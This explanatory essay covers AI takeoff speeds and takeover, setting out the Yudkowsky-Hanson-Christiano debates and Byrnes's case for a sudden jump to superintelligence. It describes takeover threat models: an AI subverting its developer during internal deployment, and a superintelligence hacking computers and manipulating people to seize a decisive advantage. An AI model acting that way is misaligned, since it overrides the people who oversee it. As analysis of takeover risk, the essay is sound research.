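# Could an AI take control before it transforms the economy? Fast takeover and gradual transition

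## What takeoff, takeover and economic integration mean

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control of the future against the wishes of humans, who cannot reverse it. Researchers disagree about how likely a takeover is. They also disagree about whether the world will still look much as it does today when an AI first becomes able to seize control, or whether AI will already run much of it.

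When a company builds an AI system that could defeat any government that tried to stop it, the world might look much as it does today. People might still drive the lorries and staff the ministries, and economic statistics might look normal. Or the world might have lived with AI for a long time. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers a case in which developers fully automate AI research only at the end of 2045. By then, AI would probably have been a deep part of the economy and society for years, and people who work on AI safety would have had two more decades to think.

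### Takeoff

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to *superintelligence*, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

The idea that this period might be short goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who noted in 1965 that designing machines is intellectual work. He argued that a machine that beat every human at such work could therefore design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes this passage in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) and adds that many people have since questioned the word "unquestionably". *Intelligence explosion* now means a rapid rise in AI ability that comes from *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI does the research that makes better AI, which then does that research better.

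Whether the process explodes depends on how much further improvement each improvement produces. Yudkowsky compares this to k in a nuclear reactor, the average number of new neutrons that one neutron goes on to produce. If AI's k is below one, each round gains less than the last and progress dies out. If it is slightly above one, growth picks up gradually and humans have some chance to react. An explosion requires k well above one and further improvements that arrive quickly, without a wait for new chip factories.

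All of this is distinct from an economic boom. The economist Robin Hanson modelled an economy in which computers run copies of human brains as workers, and concluded that world output could double in months. Hanson's model has explosive growth without an intelligence explosion because, as Yudkowsky points out, it contains no mind smarter than an existing person.

Recursive self-improvement is also a matter of degree. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), gives a hypothetical example in which Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster and its staff spend about 0.5 percent of their working hours searching. The company saves 0.05 percent of its work time, so its next improvement comes about 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback is too small for anyone to notice. The loop becomes powerful after what Bostrom calls "crossover",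 the point at which a system's own work becomes the main source of its further improvement.

Bostrom also supplied the best-known classification of takeoffs by length, which AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* gives in short form:

- fast: minutes to days
- moderate: months or years
- slow: decades or centuries

Other writers define fast and slow takeoff differently. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 of self-improvement that reaches superintelligence in "weeks or less". Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, takes that phrase as representative and sets the cut-off for "fast" at a couple of weeks. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord count a takeoff that takes months as fast and one that takes years as slow. So one person who predicts a "slow takeoff" may mean three years and another a century.

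For safety, the important difference between fast and gradual takeoff is whether anyone has time to respond. A *fast takeoff* lasts days to months, which is too short for institutions to react. In a *gradual takeoff*, each stage of AI changes the world before the next arrives. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, calls this "slow takeoff". By his test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

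The term "slow takeoff" is misleading because gradual progress can still be fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares gradual AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is only a little higher than the one next to it but the slope is very steep. It discusses a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from 20 percent of human jobs (by economic value) to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within one more.

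### Ability, diffusion and control

"Takeoff speed" can mean how fast AI's abilities rise, how fast AI spreads through the economy, or how soon humans could lose control. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) distinguishes the first, "capabilities takeoff", from the second, "impact takeoff".

Capabilities takeoff concerns what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Davidson's main measure is the time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. Each task is weighted by what people earned doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year if they tried. There must also be enough computing power to replace all the human workers at those tasks.

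Impact takeoff concerns AI's actual effect on the world. Davidson measures it from the point when AI has a significant effect (in economic terms, when it adds about $5 trillion a year to world output) to a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, such as a tenfold rise in the growth rate. The economic effect is usually measured by *gross world product* (GWP), the total yearly output of the world economy. One of Davidson's measures is the time yearly GWP growth takes to rise from 5 percent, already well above the recent 3 percent, to 20 percent.

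A fast capabilities takeoff makes a fast impact takeoff more likely, but the two can happen at different speeds. AI's abilities might improve quickly while regulation and safety concerns keep advanced AI out of most workplaces, with those barriers then falling over many decades. Or firms might adopt advanced AI more readily than they adopted earlier, less capable systems, so that its impact grows faster than its abilities did. Davidson's extreme example is a world where regulation prevents almost all economic effects of AI until a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with what people want, suddenly disempowers humanity. By Davidson's definitions, that is an extremely fast impact takeoff, even though there would have been no sign of it in growth figures.

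Physical limits can also hold output back. In Davidson's growth model, even unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold if technology and the stock of machines and buildings stay fixed. Davidson therefore puts more weight on measures of ability than on measures of output. Economic figures also lag, and may change only long after dangerous abilities exist.

*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology into firms, public bodies and daily life, and economic integration is the result: how much of the economy's work already depends on AI. The historical range is wide. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and human researchers checked, collect examples from both ends. American manufacturing waited two to four decades after it first adopted electricity for productivity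 gains across the sector. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. (Having users is a much lower bar than raising productivity, so the comparison flatters AI somewhat.)

Diffusion also has a stage that outsiders do not see, since a new ability usually exists first within the company that developed it. *Internal deployment* is a developer's use of its own AI systems before releasing them, or without releasing them at all.

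Loss of control need not track how capable AI is or how widely it is used. Luuk distinguishes a system's intelligence from its knowledge and from the actions its permissions and tools allow. A mediocre system with authority over something dangerous can affect the world far more than a brilliant one that cannot act or communicate.

Ability and diffusion together give four simple cases.

| | Diffusion is fast | Diffusion is slow |
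|---|---|---|
| **Ability rises fast** | AI passes human experts within months, and firms everywhere switch to each new version within weeks. | AI automates research inside one laboratory and passes its makers within months, while hospitals, banks and ministries still work as before. *Early takeover is most likely to go unseen here.* |
| **Ability rises slowly** | Each year's AI is only a little better, but firms adopt it at once, and it runs payrolls and warehouses long before it can outthink its users. | AI improves over decades and employers reorganise around it over decades, much as factories did with electric motors. |

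The note in the upper right cell is about how visible a takeover would be, not how probable it is or whether the world is heading for that cell. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra describes how this case would look from outside in *Not all short timelines are created equal*. On the classic fast-takeoff view, AI spends some months improving its own software while physical technology barely changes. It then produces, in months, weeks or even days, inventions that would have taken humans centuries. Someone watching factories and laboratories for signs of trouble would see very little until late.

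### Takeover and the point of no return

One route to takeover is a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for one actor to overcome all opposition if it chooses. Bostrom, who introduced the term, wrote of advantages sufficient for an actor "to achieve complete world domination". The actor could be an AI, or a company or state that commands one. According to Cotra, if AI progress is so fast that a six-month lead in AI turns into a lead of centuries in weapons technology, the country that gets there first probably has such an advantage.

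It may be too late to prevent a takeover well before anyone conquers anything. The *point of no return* is the time after which humans have lost most of their ability to prevent a takeover, even if nothing visible has happened. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, argues that this is the date to forecast, and gives three examples of how it might pass:

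- A superhuman AI is still in confinement, but nobody knows how to give it safe goals. Rivals will soon build and release their own, and there is no time to persuade them not to.
- Weak, narrow AIs earn so much money across the economy that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow development or keep AI out of positions of power.
- AI is good at persuasion and not much else, and it has damaged public debate so badly that governments cannot take the risk seriously.

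The example of the profitable narrow AIs is set in a gradual takeoff, so the idea does not require a fast one. Kokotajlo also allows that there may be no single day, and that influence over the future may instead disappear gradually over several years.

An *early takeover* is one that happens, or becomes unavoidable, before AI has noticeably sped up world economic growth. Suppose a takeover becomes unavoidable in a year of ordinary 3 percent growth, and the AIs take power openly five years later, during an enormous boom. That still counts as early, because the boom came too late to serve as a warning.

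### Who expects what

Yudkowsky and Bostrom are the main sources of the view that one system could improve so quickly that it gets far ahead of an unprepared world. Christiano expects weaker AI to transform the economy first, so the world would already be changing very fast by the time any AI could take over. Hanson also expects growth to accelerate across the whole economy, with no single system far ahead. Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, argues that a takeover might come before growth accelerates, partly because AI's abilities take time to show up in output. On this view, a modest advantage could be enough to take over. Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, focus on internal deployment, where an AI might subvert the company that runs it before the public knows what it can do.

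People who hold the remaining position reject the idea of a sudden takeover, but they agree on little else. Jan Kulveit and colleagues worry that people will gradually lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, politics and culture. *Nice-ish smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* assumes an orderly transition, with something like property rights and a protected Earth, but still predicts that ordinary humans will die out within decades. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people can keep control, in large part because AI reaches the real world slowly. In *A distillation of Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan*, a summary of their conversation, Narayanan lists unreliability, cost and vulnerability to malicious instructions among the obstacles, and says that quick progress on all of them, even for one application, would significantly change his assessment.

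How soon people expect human-level AI does not reliably predict which of these camps they belong to. Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about extinction now expect human-level AI within a few years, but think the world will take far longer to change. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to map the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast and found something similar. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, an optimist, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do at present. They disagree about questions such as how fast new capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

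### Why the order of events matters for safety

If AI changes the world in stages, people can learn from each stage. Davidson expects safety research to be most useful on systems that closely resemble the dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous. A faster takeoff leaves less time to study such systems and less time for "warning shots", incidents that give clear evidence of the risk before the point of no return. Fewer people will be paying attention when a warning shot occurs. Institutions would also have less time to learn. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that by default the world would have no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error.

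A faster takeoff leaves less time for progress to spread around the world, so fewer companies and countries have comparable systems and one of them is more likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage. A slower takeoff lets more actors catch up, but it also gives AI time to alter the balance between states, or between attack and defence in computer security, so specific plans that people make now may not fit the new conditions. Davidson notes that, for a given difficulty of building human-level AI, a faster takeoff also means that human-level AI arrives later, because the weaker systems that come before it do less to speed up research.

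A slower takeoff gives researchers more time, but they may not use it well. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* suggests that someone might halt a project that clearly risks a sudden jump, whereas researchers who advance in small steps may never stop to examine each one carefully. How much they learn along the way also depends on whether an AI with twice a human's abilities fails in the same ways as a far more capable one.

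## The view that one system jumps ahead of an unprepared world

In the autumn of 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson argued for several weeks, on a blog they both wrote for, about whether a single AI project could overtake the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could, because recursive self-improvement might take a small team's program far ahead of anything its rivals had within weeks. They called this jump "foom", a name people still use.

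*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* treats k, the number in Yudkowsky's reactor comparison, as the return on an investment. The investment is the thinking an AI puts into its own design, and the return is the extra ability it gains.

Yudkowsky looked at evolution because nobody had such an AI to measure. Animals had brains for hundreds of millions of years before the human and chimpanzee lines separated, about six or seven million years ago. Since then, our lineage has gone from living like apes to building spacecraft, with a brain only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. If each gain in intelligence had been far harder to evolve than the one before, this last stretch should have been the slowest. A self-improving AI would also have feedback that evolution lacked, since cleverer apes did not make natural selection any more effective.

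Hanson doubted that one team could suddenly acquire general cleverness. He argued that a capable mind needs many parts, mostly accumulated knowledge and specialised methods, and that no single part matters very much. Many firms build these parts, sell them to each other and copy each other's. A firm with one brilliant part still depends on others for the rest, so its lead stays small and the whole economy speeds up together. Farming and industry each made growth much faster without putting one village or factory in charge of the world. Hanson also read the human case differently. He thought our ancestors stood out because they could copy each other's discoveries, which supports his emphasis on sharing.

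Hanson's best example was Douglas Engelbart, the engineer whose laboratory developed the computer mouse in the 1960s. Engelbart wanted to build tools that would help his team build better tools, which is in principle recursive self-improvement. The tools were very good, but the team did not get far ahead of the rest of the world.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop left out the most important step, improving the programmer's brain, which still does nearly all of the thinking. A mouse only makes the programmer a little faster. He also thought AI projects would find it hard to trade parts, because AIs with different internal designs cannot simply swap pieces of what they know. A project that found a large improvement might therefore keep its advantage.

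Modern AI partly supports both Hanson's view and Yudkowsky's. Several large companies have comparable systems, as Hanson would expect. But those systems gained ability in law, programming and chemistry at once through one general method, training a large network on an enormous amount of text, rather than through the assembly of thousands of separately built skills. That looks more like Yudkowsky's picture.

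### Two routes to a fast takeoff

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom reduced the question to a fraction:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

*Optimisation power* is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, whether from people or from the system itself. *Recalcitrance* is how hard the system is to improve. A fast takeoff requires optimisation power to be large relative to recalcitrance, which can happen in two ways.

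Suppose that ten points of ability separate the first impressive AI from superintelligence, and that each point takes 100 researcher-years of work. A project with 100 researchers gains one point a year and reaches superintelligence in ten years.

Now suppose the difficulty doubles with every point, but the AI joins the research and total effort quadruples with every point. The first point still takes a year, the second takes six months, the third three months, and the tenth about 17 hours. Alternatively, suppose the project stays small, with a constant ten people, but someone discovers a method that reduces the work needed for a point to two researcher-years.

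| | Steady progress | Effort rises steeply | Difficulty falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost of the first point** | 100 researcher-years | 100 researcher-years | 2 researcher-years |
| **Cost of the tenth point** | 100 researcher-years | 51,200 researcher-years | 2 researcher-years |
| **Effort at the start** | 100 researchers | 100 researchers | 10 researchers |
| **Effort at the tenth point** | 100 researchers | equal to 26 million researchers | 10 researchers |
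| **Time for all ten points** | 10 years | 2 years | 2 years |

(The middle column flatters the AI, since it assumes that 26 million researchers can finish in hours what a few would finish in centuries. Real projects have to wait for experiments.)

Both routes take two years, but they would look very different from outside. The first needs machine labour that somebody would have to house, power and pay for, while the second needs ten people and a good idea.

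### A missing algorithm

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes 2025) defends the second route and is currently the most developed argument for a sudden jump. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, estimates that more than 95 percent of people in AI safety and governance treat large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, as being on a smooth path to superintelligence. He thinks that a different kind of algorithm will reach superintelligence and that language models never will, though the essay doesn't argue for the claim about language models.

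Byrnes supports the second half with an existence proof, the human brain. The cortex, its folded outer layer, consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Byrnes takes it to be more or less one learning algorithm, which starts out random and learns everything else. The instructions for building the brain fit in a small genome, and not much evolution separates us from chimpanzees. Yet with this one design, unmodified, people invented farming, science and rockets, none of which had much to do with life on the savannah. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do. Byrnes points out that a correct and complete theory could run on a computer and do what a cortex does. So a very powerful learning algorithm, which he calls a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", exists and nobody has yet worked it out.

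Byrnes thinks that with such an algorithm, neither people nor AIs will need to do development work to fit AI to a new job. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot by practising for a few hours, without a research programme, and an AI with the same kind of algorithm would learn the same way. Many economists assume instead that people will have to do a lot of development work to fit AI to, say, industrial design. People who expect language models to become very capable often reply that AIs will do that work.

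He expects developers to need between 0 and 30 person-years of work to get the new approach from looking irrelevant to producing superintelligence. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which language models improve until they automate AI research, and where he estimates the same progress takes millions of person-years.

Byrnes argues that the gap would be small because the two kinds of system learn differently. A language model gets most of its power from imitating human writing, so it becomes useful long before it can match an expert. A brain-like system has to learn from nothing, as children do. Byrnes mentions the deaf children in Nicaragua who had no sign language to copy and created one. Until such a system can use language and do intellectual work that language models cannot, nobody will pay it much attention. By the time it can, he argues, its makers will have solved nearly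 every problem that might have stopped it from going further. He compares this to AlphaZero, the Go and chess program that learned by playing against itself, because it took little extra work to get past the level of a skilled human once the program had reached it.

AI could also improve well beyond the human level. Developers could add neurons, run the system faster, or make a million copies that share what they learn. He estimates the gap at two years at most, and possibly zero, because a single training run might start below the level where anyone would notice and finish above every human. The resulting system would not know everything. For example, it might not know what the word "cryptocurrency" meant, but after a day of reading and experimenting it might understand the subject better than any expert.

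### No warning and no deployment

Byrnes guesses that one gaming computer's graphics chip could run a system with human-level ability at human speed, and could even train it from scratch. Training would take about a thousandth of the computing power used to train a leading language model in 2022. In practice, he expects researchers to use something like ten data-centre chips and finish training in a couple of weeks. People who think outsiders would see a superintelligence coming usually argue that data centres are hard to hide, but a government that watched every large one would gain only a little, because tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford a training run this small.

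Byrnes doubts that anyone would put the new systems to work before superintelligence arrived. Until shortly before then, they would be less useful than the language models already on sale, and their developers would not need revenue to pay for chips. An engineer could spend a month making the system much better instead of turning it into a product, and people would want time to study it before deploying it. He is not sure that developers would use the systems much internally either. So he expects superintelligence to appear in a world much like today's, but with better chips and chatbots, and without the years of visibly accelerating growth that Paul Christiano predicts.

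Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that the system pulls ahead because it improves itself. Byrnes thinks self-improvement would only speed up a jump that is already fast. He expects a sharp jump even if the AI never does any AI research, because the difficulty in Bostrom's fraction is so low that ordinary human effort is enough. He also thinks an AI that can do excellent AI research can do excellent work in every other field, so the dangerous part will already have happened by then.

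Byrnes grants that the developers could choose to go slowly if one group were far ahead, kept the algorithm secret and used its lead for testing. He thinks this would give them months. He also doubts that safety researchers could rely on the new systems for help, because inventing superintelligence would be even easier for any system good enough to help with safety research.

The argument must then show how a very capable AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage. Byrnes uses the idea of *free energy*, which he credits to Yudkowsky by way of Christiano. Free energy means opportunities for gaining power that nobody has used yet. Examples include a profitable business that no one has started, an insecure computer that no one has hacked, and a person whom a skilled enough manipulator could win over but whom no one has yet manipulated or warned. A superintelligence may find an enormous amount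 of free energy in a world where a clever human would find none.

Christiano's hope is that well-behaved AIs will use up the free energy first. If they have already started the businesses and secured the computers, a hostile AI that comes later finds little left to take. Byrnes replies that each large increase in ability creates new free energy. Suppose that AIs of middling intelligence spread around the world for five years and take every opportunity they can find. When a superintelligence arrives it sees opportunities that they could not, and it can outbid or crush them. He considers versions with three steps and with five, and concludes that at least one step would always be large enough to matter. Avoiding this would take a far more gradual climb than he finds plausible. (He also thinks that such an AI could survive without human workers almost from the start, a separate question about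 factories and power grids.)

This reply depends on the size of the steps. One step would probably be enormous if there were five over two years, but might not be if there were fifty over ten years. Which of these to expect can't be inferred from the idea of free energy and has to come from the claim about 0 to 30 person-years.

### Would someone have found it already?

Christiano objected in a 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky that very profitable inventions seldom remain undiscovered. Thousands of well-paid people are looking for better AI. If a method existed that needed a thousandth of the computing power, one of them would surely have found at least a poor version of it.

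Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare. He lists some ideas that could have come much earlier, including wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin and a new shape of baseball bat that appeared in 2025. These are weak comparisons because, unlike AI, suitcase design did not attract billions of dollars a year. His better reply is that the brain's cortex shows at least one important learning algorithm remains undiscovered after decades of work and billions of dollars. But this history also counts against him, because if so much effort has produced only toy models, the remaining work may consist of many hard discoveries that could arrive one at a time.

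Ryan Greenblatt made a stronger form of the objection in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, arguing that people usually get a bad version of a technology before they get a good one. The first brain-like systems would be inefficient, so they would first become useful on very large clusters of chips, perhaps in combination with language models. Greenblatt expects that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, someone would use a far bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. He argues that a simple core would not prevent this, because the core of a modern language model can be explained in about 30 pages, yet it took years of work to get from that idea to today's systems.

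Greenblatt also interprets AlphaZero differently. He estimates that going from a skilled Go player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much computing power, a gap that is small in some ways and large in others. Earlier Go and chess programs also spent years within the range of human skill.

Another commenter argued that the brain's algorithm must consist of parts that were each useful when they appeared, because natural selection keeps a change only if it helps straight away. If there are 20 parts, researchers might find five, build something moderately impressive, and then spend years on the other 15. Byrnes answered that a system with parts missing would not be impressive, because it would still do nothing that language models cannot. This is possible, but it makes the claim depend on a coincidence, because the last missing part would have to carry the system past both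 existing language models and humans. A third commenter suggested how that could happen. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines that all worked, but someone who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the final piece is in.

Language models offer some evidence on the disagreement about small advances. If their progress came from thousands of minor improvements in the algorithm, the next kind of AI might need thousands as well. Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) examines where that progress came from. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had guessed that better methods cut the cost of reaching a given level of ability about fourfold every year. Byrnes thinks that such figures combine several kinds of improvement. The Transformer, the network design that language models adopted around 2018,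 made a huge difference. Since then, he estimates, improvements to the core learning algorithm have added up to less than a tenfold gain, or about 30 percent a year. Most of the rest came from better training data and from fitting software to particular chips, and the gains from the latter are limited.

He checks the estimate against nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs about 600 times less to train. He suggests that cheaper hardware plausibly accounts for a factor of 6, the learning algorithm for 5, software tuned to the hardware for 2.5, and better data for 8. He chose these factors so that they multiply to 600.

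If Byrnes is right, a new kind of AI that does not depend on human data could quickly get close to its best performance. But he calls the analogy weak evidence, and he has never trained a language model. His tenfold figure also leaves out the methods that let models work with long documents, which he considers very important but cannot quantify.

Greenblatt put the chance of the full basement story at about 3 percent. In that story, a small team with fewer than 32 top-end chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-resourced group has built powerful AI. He gave about 10 percent to a milder surprise, a sudden jump worth at least two years of ordinary progress before AI can fully automate AI research. He also counted the enormous investment in AI as modest evidence against Yudkowsky's view, which had not predicted it. He said his expectation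 of a slower takeoff did not depend much on language models reaching superintelligence. Someone could therefore accept Byrnes's premise about language models and still reject the sudden jump, because that premise does not establish that the gap between an unimpressive system and superintelligence would be short.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Byrnes argued in 2025 that a large reward does not guarantee a quick solution. His example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, which nobody had proved despite a $1 million prize and the prospect of lasting fame. He added that the difficulty of finding a proof did not mean the proof had to be intricate, since many proofs look elegant once found.

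On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude, the company's language model. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the proof is 17 million lines long in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

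Byrnes's original point still holds, because a proof existed and mathematicians missed it for 167 years. His suggestion that the answer might be simple has less support so far, though someone may still find a short proof. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

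The proof matters more for the premise that language models will not reach superintelligence, because a language model helped to prove something that no human knew how to prove. In 2025 Byrnes wrote that learning by imitation has a natural ceiling at existing human knowledge, and that it was unclear how to get much beyond it. If the ceiling exists, it is higher than that description suggests, at least in mathematics.

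Mathematics is a favourable case, though, because a computer can check whether a proof is correct. No such check exists for a business plan. Byrnes's test for human-level AI is whether it could found a company and build it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. Today's systems, he wrote, are like people who need angels to step in repeatedly and keep a large project on track. The proof also relied on human help. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting, while Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof therefore leaves open whether language models can run long projects in every field. It also does not rule out a better algorithm.

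The proof is stronger evidence against a smaller claim, Byrnes's expectation that language models would remain research aids of roughly the same kind as programming libraries and search engines. No search engine has contributed a crucial step to a proof like this one, and a model that can do so might also help to find the missing algorithm. Byrnes said in 2025 that he did not much care who or what found it, because he was concerned with the world afterwards. But his conclusion also depends on the world beforehand. If language models are good enough to make the discovery, people will already have put highly capable AIs to work by the time superintelligence arrives, and the world will not be much like that of 2025. His argument will then rest heavily on his claim that a large enough jump overwhelms whatever came before.

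Two weeks after the proof, Byrnes (2026) restated his position in *My AGI safety research* with only minor updates. He wrote that the brain's learning algorithm is "different from and more powerful than LLMs". But if language models reach superintelligence first, the sudden jump would not start the way he describes, because they have improved in public over several years, on billions of dollars' worth of chips.

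## The view that rapid economic growth comes first

Paul Christiano expects superintelligence to develop from the kind of AI that companies already sell, after that AI has changed the world. He argued for this view in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes him as the heir to Robin Hanson's side of the debate with Yudkowsky, although Christiano does not rely on Hanson's claim that a mind is made of many separate parts.

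Christiano's argument has two premises. The first is that a somewhat worse version of a technology is easier to build, so somebody builds it earlier. The second is that a somewhat worse version of an extremely powerful AI would still be enormously valuable, both to the economy and to an army. An AI that can raise world output by, say, 50 percent in a year should therefore exist before one that can double it in a year. Christiano thought the gap between the two would probably be years, rather than months or decades. He therefore expected superintelligence to arrive in a world where "crazy stuff is already happening".

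Much of the argument rests on financial incentives. Suppose a company could raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, half that sum might have bought an AI that could only transform the world, along with six months of enormous profits. Christiano thinks someone would almost certainly have made that earlier investment. The same reasoning applies to military power, because a rival that spent less but started earlier would already have a large advantage and could use it against the latecomer.

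By Christiano's test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. If the periods could overlap, the test would be trivial, since any year in which output doubles lies inside a four-year period in which it also doubles. He expects the same pattern earlier on, with output doubling over eight years before it doubles over two.

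| Time for output to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 23 years (roughly the recent rate) | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

All of this would be fast by historical standards. The fastest past doubling of the world economy listed in Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* took 15 years and ended in 1977, a growth rate of a little under 5 percent a year. If the next four doublings took eight, four, two and one years, the economy would be sixteen times its present size after fifteen years, whereas growth at 3 percent a year would make it about 1.6 times as large. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, which criticises Christiano's reasoning, notes that even his version is much faster than any mainstream view. Christiano warned that governments would have only a few years to respond and could easily fail if they had not prepared.

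### Christiano's replies to the arguments for a jump

Christiano thinks the best argument against his view is the argument from human evolution, which Yudkowsky had used against Hanson. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours and almost no technology. If the last AI before human level is like a chimpanzee, it will be nearly useless and have little effect on the economy.

He replies that natural selection gradually improves whatever helps an animal leave descendants. It did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, and abilities it doesn't select for, such as doing science, can change abruptly as a side effect. AI developers do try to make useful systems at every stage, so he expects usefulness to rise more smoothly.

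In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through the essay section by section and then argued with Christiano about it, and they disagreed about nearly every step (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). Yudkowsky pointed out that natural selection favoured people who could chip handaxes and outwit each other, not people who could do physics, yet the same brains turned out to be able to build nuclear reactors. He concluded that there must be designs in which a small change opens up a huge range of abilities at once. This is a good reason to think that such designs exist, but a weaker reason to think that AI developers will reach one before they have built and sold many cruder systems. Yudkowsky also allowed that modern training methods might follow a somewhat smoother path than evolution did.

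Part of this disagreement is about biology, which Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed again a few days later. Christiano guessed that humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in having more neurons. Yudkowsky objected that elephants have brains three or four times as heavy as ours, and that if size were enough, large dinosaurs could have evolved big brains long before we did. He thinks our ancestors first evolved better mental machinery, which then made extra neurons worth having. Christiano answered that brains had been growing faster and faster in both primates and birds, so whatever was special began well before humans and chimpanzees separated. They did not settle the question, but Yudkowsky agreed that his view of takeoff would change if size turned out to be the main difference, because intelligence would then look more like something you get predictably by adding more of the same.

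Another argument for a jump is that AI may lack a single crucial ingredient, and nothing will work well until someone finds it. Christiano thinks this is rare in the history of technology, and that progress in AI has depended less on single insights than people suppose. He gives a similar answer to the idea that a mind above some threshold can learn anything. If such generality is so valuable, he argues, designers will accept slow and expensive systems to get it early, and the first general systems will be weak.

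Yudkowsky found this plausible as a claim about technology but thought it proved far too little. Christiano's view requires an AI that is general enough to double the world economy in four years, yet limited enough that nobody turns it into something world-ending in that time. The argument about thresholds doesn't guarantee such a long interval. I. J. Good's old worry about self-improvement raises the same difficulty, because the length of the interval depends on how quickly the feedback from self-improvement strengthens.

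Christiano replies that an AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before one that is great at it. He guessed that the time a new AI would need to improve itself to superintelligence, without help, might halve every year. At that rate, an AI that needs two years would arrive about thirteen years before one that needs two hours, so it would have finished long before the faster one existed. He expects AI to take over its own development when it contributes more than human researchers do. If AI had been doubling in usefulness every year until then, the next two doublings might take six months and three months.

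Yudkowsky agreed that the two-year system would come first, but not that it would come more than two years earlier. In his reactor comparison, going from 0.999 to 1.001 new neutrons per neutron crosses the threshold for a growing reaction. This shows that a small improvement can change the outcome completely, but not how quickly that change would happen. At 1.001, a reaction needs about 700 rounds to double. If one round of AI research takes a day, doubling takes nearly two years, and if a round takes a minute, doubling takes about twelve hours. Christiano's smooth curve and Yudkowsky's threshold could both be right, and the length of a round would determine whether people experienced the change as gradual or sudden.

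### Has output ever jumped?

Anyone can apply Christiano's test to the past. AI Impacts looked for any period in which world output doubled without first having doubled over a period four times as long. Such a case would be a precedent for a fast takeoff by this standard.

It found two cases in which output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming, and probably had not doubled in the 24,000 years before that. Records for those 24,000 years are so thin that the second case relies on extrapolating the last recorded growth rate, at which output would have taken about 45,000 years to double.

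Nothing since then passes, including the industrial revolution. Davidson compares each doubling with the one before it, using figures compiled by David Roodman. Output was growing fast enough to double in 223 years in the period up to 1820, in 83 years in the period up to 1870, and in 33 years in the period up to 1913.

Each of these doubling times was shorter than the one before by a factor of two to three, whereas a fast takeoff requires a factor of more than four. Christiano's best guess was that the factor would be about two at each step of the AI transition. Davidson's best guess was that it would reach three or four at a couple of steps.

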